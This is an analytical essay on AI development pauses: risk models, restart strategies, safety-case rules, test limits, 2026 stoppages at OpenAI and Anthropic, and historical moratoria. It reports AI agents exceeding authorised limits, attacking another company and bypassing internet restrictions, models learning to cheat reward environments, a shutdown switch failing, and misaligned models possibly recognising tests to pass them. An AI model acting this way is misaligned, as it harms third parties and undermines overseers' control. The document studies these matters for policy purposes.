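The idea that speed can lower risk comes from a broader argument about technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of welfare, from any technology. In its simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The cumulative hazard from each level is then the hazard rate at that level multiplied by the time spent there, so moving through the levels faster can't raise the total. Stopping forever makes catastrophe certain eventually, because even a small constant hazard keeps adding up.

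This seems to count against any pause, but the model assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up or slows down together. An AI pause is meant to hold back capabilities while safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor. The safety factor falls over time as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, and k is less than 1, cumulative hazard over all future time is

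1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. Once k reaches 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Slower growth is safer in this example because protection improves over time. The example should be more relevant than the simplest model to someone who expects alignment research to progress steadily during a pause.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes people safer indirectly. A richer society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it will give up more to reduce risk. The hazard rate could therefore rise for a while and then fall, as pollution has in some countries as they grew rich. A pause that delayed this wealth might also delay spending on safety. But this assumes governments respond sensibly to danger, and they acknowledge that extreme enough policy failures can reverse the effect.

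Gan's result for the restart depends more directly on their treatment of what they call transition risk, which is close to step hazard. If the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way, doing the experiments faster leaves the total risk unchanged. Gan assumes this by making monthly step hazard proportional to speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes a passage from the paper's December 2025 version on the case where hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, so that faster growth increases transition risk.

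After a pause, new models could easily arrive faster than people can evaluate and understand them. Outside evaluators who could check one new model a month might have to check two, and a laboratory might start training its next model before anyone understood the last. Bostrom raises another possible danger, that people would have no time to adapt.

Gan doesn't calculate how strong this effect would have to be, but it can be worked out from the scenario's formulas. Suppose monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed, so that doubling the speed quadruples the hazard. If the risk without a pause is still 75 percent, the year's pause with a fast restart now raises it to about 78 percent. The pause breaks even when doubling the speed slightly more than triples monthly step hazard. If the effect is weaker, the overhang is helpful or harmless in this scenario, provided the pause comes at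 the start.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still favour growth, concluding that the lowest-risk rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high. Their conclusion concerns technology as a whole, so it doesn't settle how fast one laboratory should develop AI after a year's pause.

### Restarting slowly

A laboratory doesn't have to use its overhang for capability research. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory uses half its computing power for capability research before the pause. A year later, one eighth of the larger total provides the same amount, so the laboratory can repeat its old path exactly and use the rest for customers or safety.

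The share that repeats the old path falls quickly as the pause gets longer:

| Length of pause | If computing power doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 35% |
| 1 year | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 5 years | 0.05% | 1.6% |

A slow restart therefore removes the danger of extra speed without limiting the number of chips, and it gives researchers more time to learn between models. This is why, in Gan's scenario, an early pause that devotes the freed computing power to safety leaves a 15 percent risk if the restart is slow and about 20 percent if it is fast.

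Slower development needn't leave customers much worse off in the long run. If research productivity is what Gan assumes, the policy of this type with the smallest loss to customers that stays within the scenario's limit on monthly hazard puts all computing power into safety for 7.5 months. After the restart, 21 percent goes to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years, but only 4.1 percent over five. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

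Laboratories would be hard to slow down because each would have the chips to move much faster and could gain a lead by doing so. A limit on the *share* of computing power used for capability research would be easy to weaken because, as Gan notes, a laboratory could invest in more computing power to restore its speed. An absolute limit would avoid this. For example, a regulator could initially cap each laboratory's computing power for capability research at the amount it used before the pause, then raise the cap on a schedule.

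Better methods are a harder problem because inspectors can count chips but can't easily measure how much progress each chip allows. Suppose researchers find a way during the pause to make the same progress with half the computing power. After a year, the old path would take about 6 percent of the total instead of 12.5 percent, so a limit based on the old amount would let development run faster than intended.

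The research restrictions in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would slow improvements in chips and methods, although factories could still add to the stock of chips. Barnett and Scher take a similar approach in their 2025 agenda but leave much of it open, including how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long-term moratorium and which computing power they would need to monitor after a halt began.

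If speed itself is dangerous, stopping chip growth makes a fast restart less risky. When hazard rises with the square of speed, the useless one-year pause leaves a risk of 76 percent if computing power stays constant and 78 percent if it keeps growing. Under Gan's own assumption, the risk is 76 percent if computing power stays constant and only 70 percent if it grows. A slow restart avoids having to rely on either assumption, and it leaves the additional chips available for safety experiments.

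### What should governments require first?

Proposals for a pause usually require some assurance that the next models will be safe before development resumes. Barnett and Scher's standard is "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any restart, since nobody could show that the risk was zero. They presumably mean that there should be good evidence that the risk is very low, but they give no number.

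The AI Futures Project proposes a numerical risk limit, such as 1 percent a month for each company. Gan calls this approach a safety-case regime. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Regulators applying such a cap to a restart would need to consider later models as well as the first. The limit in Gan's main scenario is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. At the start of the takeoff, the hazard is less than a tenth of this limit, so the laboratory could meet it without pausing. But at full speed, the hazard reaches about 24 times the limit by the final model.

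A useful condition must therefore cover every model that developers plan to build before the next review. How long the pause must last depends partly on how they plan to restart. If the laboratory pauses at once, moves the freed computing power to safety and later repeats its old path with the usual 5 percent for safety, it would have to pause for 17.2 months to keep the hazard of every later model below the limit. If it instead put all its computing power into safety during the pause, and everything not needed for capability research into safety after the restart, a year would be enough, even if research were only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

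A monthly cap may also permit more danger than it appears to. If hazard stayed at Gan's limit for all 30 months of the pause and takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The actual risk in the scenario is much lower because hazard is well below the cap most of the time, but the cap does not guarantee this. Gan mentions a budget for cumulative hazard as an alternative. Keeping the total chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff below 5 percent would require an average hazard of no more than about 0.003 a month.

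### How much can a test tell them?

Bostrom models a decision in which the risk is unknown and tests provide evidence about it. Once a system capable of AGI exists, its developers treat seven levels of catastrophe risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. They then work to make the system safer. Each time this work cuts the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time.

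After each test result, the developers decide whether to launch or keep working, so the best plan is a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed launch date. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's cases, the expected delay is short, and testing improves the outcome on average, though only slightly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

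Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at distinguishing moderate risks. The table shows how often a system would pass if its risk stayed the same between tests:

| Risk of catastrophe | Passes one test | Passes five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.03% |

Suppose developers know that the risk is either 10 or 80 percent and consider both equally likely. If the system passes two tests, the lower figure becomes 20 times as likely as the higher one. If the choice is between 10 and 20 percent, the system would have to pass 26 tests to give the same confidence, assuming the risk stays constant. In Bostrom's model the risk falls between tests, so a system that starts at either level soon passes almost every time, and no number of passes could make an initial risk of 10 percent twice as likely as one of 20 percent.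 The difference matters less by then, but a government that wanted to restart at 10 percent and not at 20 would have learned very little in the early months, when it might most want to decide.

Real tests could be less informative than this. Bostrom treats each result as independent, but a misaligned model that recognised one test might recognise them all. It could then pass 26 tests as easily as one, and its record would be almost no evidence that it was aligned. Tests that differ greatly from one another, or that examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour, should be harder to pass in this way.

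Using tests to decide when to end a pause on frontier development raises a further problem, because the government has to judge models that nobody has trained yet. Bostrom's developers test the finished system before launching it, but a government can't run the decisive test until development has resumed.

This is a strong reason to restart one generation at a time. Governments could approve a limited increase in capability, test the result and only then allow the next increase. Each approval would depend on a forecast about a model only slightly more capable than those researchers had already studied, and each new model would test the last forecast. A fast restart would leave much less time for this. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause followed by a fast restart cuts the time taken by the last half of the capability gain from about three months to about two. An alignment test in which agents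 work for ten days at a time would use up much of those two months.

### Who would decide?

Companies have the best access to their models but also the most to gain from a restart. Using outside assessors, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would reduce this conflict of interest, but the assessors would still have to estimate the risk of catastrophe from test results and arguments. Gan assumes in the model that someone can measure the hazard, and lists this as a limitation.

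Assessment could also become a formality. Bostrom warns that badly designed regulation could produce "safety theater", in which companies concentrate on compliance and neglect the real risks. A safety case would be especially vulnerable to this if assessors accepted a standard set of documents and had no power to demand a new experiment. He adds that even good tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

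Tests will often fail to settle whether a risk is acceptable, so much depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. A pause with a fixed end date favours a restart, because opponents of restarting have to persuade governments to extend it. Under a standard like Barnett and Scher's, development stays stopped until its supporters can show that it is safe, so unclear evidence could prolong the pause by another decade.

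Governments could accept somewhat less certainty before a restart if they could stop again quickly. Barnett and Scher want countries to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They propose building it before a halt, but it would be just as useful afterwards. If assessors approved a model and later found it more dangerous than they had thought, governments could halt development before anyone trained its successor, as long as people still controlled the approved model.

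## What happened when real programs were halted and restarted?

Halted programs have usually restarted, within weeks at AI companies and within months or years in other fields. They restarted more often because of tighter security or new rules than because research had shown that the work was safe.

The evidence is thin. It comes from four stoppages at two AI companies in 2026 and four older moratoria, which covered recombinant DNA, research that makes viruses more dangerous, nuclear weapon tests and German nuclear power. These eight cases are well known, and pauses that nobody wrote about might have gone differently. None of the eight has a comparison group, such as a similar laboratory that faced the same danger and carried on, so nobody can say how much risk any of them removed.

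### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their authorised limits and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted any use of frontier models in its research clusters that involved running code or tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller runs continued throughout, so frontier development never stopped completely.

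Most of the work OpenAI describes from those weeks was security and monitoring. Engineers isolated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, and they extended automated monitoring to training runs that had lacked it. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and this overhead continues long after the two-week halt.

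OpenAI also did some alignment work. It applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, for example to make models more honest about their own actions. It also moved safety and alignment experiments into the new secure environments before it moved other research.

The largest run resumed once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI set these requirements and decided that it had met them. The company had earlier said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but neither post specifies how much would be enough.

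Four days after the restart, OpenAI published encouraging results for Astra, its next model. In tests modelled on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. The improvement shouldn't be credited to the pause, because Astra is a different model and OpenAI attributes its better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects. The tests also cover a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about. Just over three weeks after the restart, another OpenAI agent exceeded its limits.

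### Eleven days in September

This second incident led to a broader pause. OpenAI stopped the training run involved, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to continue the pause until it had confirmed the gap in its controls was closed and had tested the system further.

Press reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because OpenAI says in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

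Much of the work may have stopped for less time than that. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI announced the pause on a Friday, presumably 25 September. If the wider pause began that day, it lasted about six days. The report also links the pause to a different set of incidents, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer.

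OpenAI used the pause to work on security. It had teams of AI agents search its research environments for weaknesses, and they found previously unknown flaws in outside software and in OpenAI's own systems. Engineers fixed these flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved the systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

The shutdown process needed attention. On 20 September the automatic shutdown switch failed to trigger, and according to NDTV Profit, staff took two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run by hand. In August, OpenAI had described a 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts. If this alert was one of them, a safeguard from the first pause had failed within weeks of being introduced.

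OpenAI decided that its conditions had been met and resumed training on 1 October, without internet access for the models. It announced this on 23 October. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

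Their statement concerns the flaws from the pilot review, not the repairs made during the September pause. Still, it means outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for part of the security that the restart relied on.

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though much of this came from a review that began in July. It also dropped plans to release Astra's successor, which had done worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The company expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

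### What did Anthropic pause?

Anthropic's main pause came the same summer, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity evaluations. The company stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with scoring rules) for unreleased models. It also paused external cyber evaluations and, briefly, internal ones.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the training pause lasted "several weeks" but doesn't give dates. During the pause, engineers built a monitor to detect attempts to exceed authorised limits during training. They had to design it so that training would not teach the model to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August with the monitor in place, but some environments stayed paused pending manual review or an improved monitor. This staggered restart seems sensible because low-risk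 work could resume before Anthropic had declared everything safe.

After further investigation, however, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviours involved, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before releasing a model.

Earlier, in April, the company had frozen all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. Staff rebuilt the system, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. This was closer to alignment work than most of what happened in the summer pauses, because it changed what the models learned in training. It also shows that a laboratory can do some alignment work by freezing one part of its process,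 without stopping frontier development.

Some flaws remained after the freeze. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents.

### The November delay

The summer pauses all followed incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular AI commentator, hoping companies would act "proactively" next time. Anthropic did so in November, when it delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had reached.

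Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring, in addition to the dozens who had already moved. The company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to make models better aligned, and checking whether major new training methods would make models harder to monitor.

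There is no restart to judge yet, and the delay will last longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress in January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.

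Outsiders can't easily tell how much development Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause prevents. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement to LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a deception. This is somewhat reassuring, but an employee might not know what the schedule would have been without the pause.

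OpenAI does not appear to have paused again in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a common limit on model capabilities until they can monitor models better. The limit would stop only developers that had reached it, and no company has agreed to the proposal.

### Was this alignment research?

Most of the work the companies describe was security work. This is a judgment from their accounts, because no company has published the hours or computing power that went to each kind of work. OpenAI said the two-week pause was meant to harden and test its research environments and extend monitoring. Its September pause was almost entirely about closing gaps. Anthropic told reporters that it wanted its summer pause to provide time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen containment, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took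 unauthorized actions* (2026).

The proportion depends partly on whether monitoring counts as alignment research. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could count, but a firewall could not. Even if all such monitoring counts, the companies mostly applied known methods more widely, and it is unclear how much they learned about why models misbehave.

Anthropic's best example of new research came in August. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that they knew models could cheat in. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model took long sequences of harmful actions to get a high score. The same model before that training misbehaved less, as did several public Claude models. This is one of the few comparisons in the record, and it supports Anthropic's view that rewarding cheating in training can cause much worse behaviour elsewhere. The experiment doesn't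 show how much the pause contributed, because researchers could have run it while other training continued.

OpenAI had a similar puzzle in September. The training run already penalised the behaviour that led to the incident, but the model did it anyway. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company said it would not resume training that model. That may well have been prudent, but it doesn't explain why the penalty failed, and a longer pause would give researchers time to find out.

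We have some reason to expect security work to dominate the first weeks of any pause. Engineers know how to repair a faulty control and can finish quickly, while the serially deep research that Ord describes might produce nothing for a year. So we can learn little from these weeks about how productive the second year of a pause would be. A company that stops for 11 days has no reason to begin a two-year experiment, and the staff it borrows from other teams expect to go back.

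Security work may also need to be redone more often than alignment work. OpenAI's agents found flaws that its engineers had missed, and more capable agents could presumably find more. A control that contains today's models might therefore need to be rebuilt for the next generation. Alignment methods can fail on new models too, but at least some of them aim to change what the model tries to do.

Under Gan's formula, even a complete two-week pause at the start of the takeoff, with the usual share of computing power going to safety, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 73.6 percent. The real pauses were partial, and nobody could detect a change of that size from what happened afterward.

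### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Biologists set the most hopeful precedent for a pause that ends by agreement. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere, in a letter to *Science*, to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. They feared that bacteria might acquire new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists appear to have observed it.

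The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. Panels of scientists sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss the results. They agreed that most work could resume under containment matched to the estimated risk. Experiments judged riskier would need stronger physical barriers or weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and a few would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976.

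Recombinant DNA research then expanded enormously, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had done countless such experiments without a reported incident.

The moratorium did not establish that the experiments were safe. Biologists agreed on precautions first and gathered much of the evidence afterwards. NIH researchers did not test one of the main fears, that bacteria carrying viral DNA could infect animals, until the late 1970s. The results were reassuring. This order worked because researchers could begin with strict containment and loosen it as they learned more. The same approach would be riskier with AI if the first serious failure were irreversible.

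### The pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–17

Forty years later, a narrower pause in biology lasted more than five times as long. In October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted between mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories. It initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them.

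The pause lasted three years and two months. The government commissioned a risk-benefit study of about 1,000 pages and a separate ethical analysis, and the National Academies held two public meetings. A federal advisory board used this material to recommend how officials should review proposals.

In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and introduced a framework under which a panel would assess the most dangerous proposals before the health department funded them. This new procedure allowed the experiments to restart, although they had not become safer.

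Officials soon approved two influenza projects, and other scientists criticised the officials for keeping the panel's reasoning secret. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. The rules produced during the three-year pause apparently did not win lasting agreement. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while the government wrote another policy.

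### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

The moratorium on nuclear tests is the closest of the four to a pause between rival AI powers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, without a treaty or inspections, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. The three countries carried out 116 tests that year, about twice as many as the year before, perhaps because they expected testing to stop.

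The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted about 34 months. During that time, diplomats argued over how to verify a ban, and the United States funded research on detecting explosions. Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, also ran about 35 very small experiments to check whether an accident could set off existing warheads, and used the results to correct designs. President Eisenhower approved these experiments although they came close to what the moratorium was supposed to stop. The people running an AI pause would face similar decisions about safety experiments that require some training of models.

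Nuclear testing restarted without any finding or agreement that allowed it. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the pause, though it did not resume testing then. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with almost no notice, and the United States followed two weeks later.

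After the moratorium on nuclear testing ended, the Soviet Union carried out nearly 60 tests in the last four months of 1961, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The following year, the world's nuclear powers carried out 178, more than in any other year. They had continued to develop weapons during the moratorium and could now test the designs that had accumulated. This resembles the overhang that people fear after an AI pause, although rising tension over Berlin and the rivals' reactions to each other also drove the increase in testing.

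President Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The failed moratorium did not prevent a more durable agreement, but the treaty was narrower than the moratorium, and underground testing continued for decades.

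### German nuclear power, 2011

Only the German case led to a permanent end. On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on her government's recent decision to let nuclear plants run longer. The government ordered the seven oldest of Germany's 17 reactors to stop for the three months, and an eighth was already out of service.

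During the moratorium, a commission of technical experts examined all the plants and found them better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, though some had weaker protection against an aircraft crash. Another commission, on ethics and energy supply, recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade.

The eight reactors never restarted. Parliament voted in June to withdraw their authorisation to produce power and to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. An energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

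A 2002 law had already committed Germany to leaving nuclear power, and Merkel's government had weakened that commitment only months before Fukushima. The three-month moratorium gave politicians time to return to a policy that had long had wide support, so it would be misleading to treat it as a safety review that unexpectedly became permanent.

### What decided when work resumed?

| Program | Length of the halt | What allowed a restart | What followed |
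|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks; largest run held until 28 August | New company requirements | Another incident on 20 September |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days at most | Company repairs and tests | Training without internet access |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | New monitoring | Most training resumed, some environments still paused |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Company judgment due in January | No restart by 3 December |
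| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Agreed containment | Rapid growth and looser rules |
| Gain-of-function funding | 38 months | A review panel | Second suspension in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests | 34 months | Nothing; one country broke off | Record testing, then a partial ban |
| German reactors | 3 months, then permanent | No restart | Last reactors closed in 2023 |

Work resumed fastest when the people who had stopped it could also set the conditions for resuming. OpenAI and Anthropic needed nobody else's consent, and the biologists at Asilomar had to persuade mainly one another. The gain-of-function pause took much longer because the decision was up to a government, which had to satisfy several agencies and many critics. Ending an international AI pause would require agreement among even more parties, unless one restarted alone, as the Soviet Union did.

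The length of a halt is a poor guide to how much anyone learned. Biologists produced workable precautions in seven months, while three years of debate over gain-of-function research left much of the dispute unresolved. Asilomar's participants only wanted precautions strict enough to begin with, which they could revise once experiments had started. Barnett and Scher's condition for an AI restart requires far stronger evidence before the next experiment begins, and none of the programs that restarted had to meet a standard like that.

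## Would a pause last as long as intended?

A pause would probably end earlier or later than intended. Rival countries may abandon it early because they can't rule out cheating by others, or a pause meant to be short may drag on because nobody can show that ending it is safe. An early breakdown looks more likely than an endless pause, since even people who fear an endless pause think it would be very hard to sustain. Whoever starts a pause should therefore expect development to resume, but not plan around a particular date.

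### How long could two rivals keep an agreement?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that stop capability research together while safety research continues. The follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower restarts in secret, the leader has to notice and respond before the follower catches up.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader stands still, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgments and derived the 81 percent from that figure.

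Neither country advances while both comply, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep accumulating chips, which doubles their research capacity every year in Gan's scenario. A follower that cheats after two years can therefore do its own research four times as fast as at the start. Copying doesn't speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by only about half, to 5.74 months.

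Gan assigns each government a set of payoffs to find out whether the countries would still cooperate. Survival is worth 1, and control over what happens afterwards is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

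| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 each |
| One cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for the cheater, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the other |

A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, but cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If the other country catches the cheater in time, it resumes development too, and both get the 1.0 of a race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping to the pause.

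When inspectors have 12 months, they can reach 32 percent even if they take 31 months on average to discover a violation. With 5.74 months, the average has to fall to 15. Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring rises in proportion to the speed of detection, with these results:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
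| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

At month 18.9, the cost of enough inspection to deter cheating reaches 1.5, which equals a country's entire gain from cooperating. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

The agreement could last longer if it also committed the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verified this. A mutual pause would then be safer and cheating less tempting, and Gan finds that cooperation could continue through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it through month 31.8. The model doesn't apply after that, because a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart at month 36.

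The pause could also be much shorter. If the leader needed two months to restart after an alarm, cooperation would last only through month 10.9. The countries would never agree to pause if monitoring cost twice as much, or if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, since the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

### Would governments really want to cheat?

Gan's payoffs are illustrative and assume milder risks than Gan's takeoff scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a compliant 36-month pause only 2.3 percent. Under the takeoff scenario's figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first prefer to let it win, because joining the race would be too dangerous. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the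 leader's threat to join it credible, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan's game also assumes that each side is tempted to cheat. It is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by advancing regardless of what the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, questions this assumption in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to go slowly as long as the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 10 percent if neither country rushes and 50 percent if one rushes alone. A country that rushed alone would probably get a world order it preferred, but it would also raise its own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

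If we put his 50 percent into Gan's formula, a successful secret advance is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.8 = 1.7, compared with 2.5 for pausing. Once the risk of a lone advance exceeds 34 percent, cheating is worth less than pausing. If both governments believed the danger was that high, growing stocks of chips wouldn't give either of them a reason to cheat. But as Carlsmith points out, the players may have false beliefs, and a government that dismisses the risk of losing control might rush whatever the other side did. Evidence about how dangerous the next models are could therefore help sustain an agreement as much as better inspection would.

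### Plan A's five-year pause

Gan offers the model as a test for agreements like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. That five-year pause would run well past every date in Gan's example. I extended Gan's equations to a 60-month pause, keeping the six-month gap at the start. By my calculation, halving the cost of monitoring would sustain cooperation for only about three years, and sustaining it for all five would require cutting the cost to roughly a sixth of the assumed level.

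In Gan's model, the follower secretly restarts its normal research program, and its computing power keeps growing. Plan A tries to avoid this problem by leaving a cheater with very little computing power. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through factory and customer records, and move them all to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (very rapid AI self-improvement) and gain a decisive advantage.

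Gan's equations support an estimate of this size. Suppose a country as well equipped as the leader hides 1.5 percent of its chips, adds no more, and starts level with the leader at the Automated Coder milestone. If it uses all the hidden chips for capability research, its takeoff would take about 15 years, compared with 18 months at full speed. If inspectors missed three times as many chips, it would take just under nine years.

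Better algorithms could shorten that considerably. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, one with 1.5 percent in about four, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. These are only the times needed to reach a frontier that stands still, and the AI Futures Project's secret project has to achieve more than that. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause leaves researchers with fewer chips for experiments, but progress could speed up again if AI did the research. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that members of its team had different intuitions about secret projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

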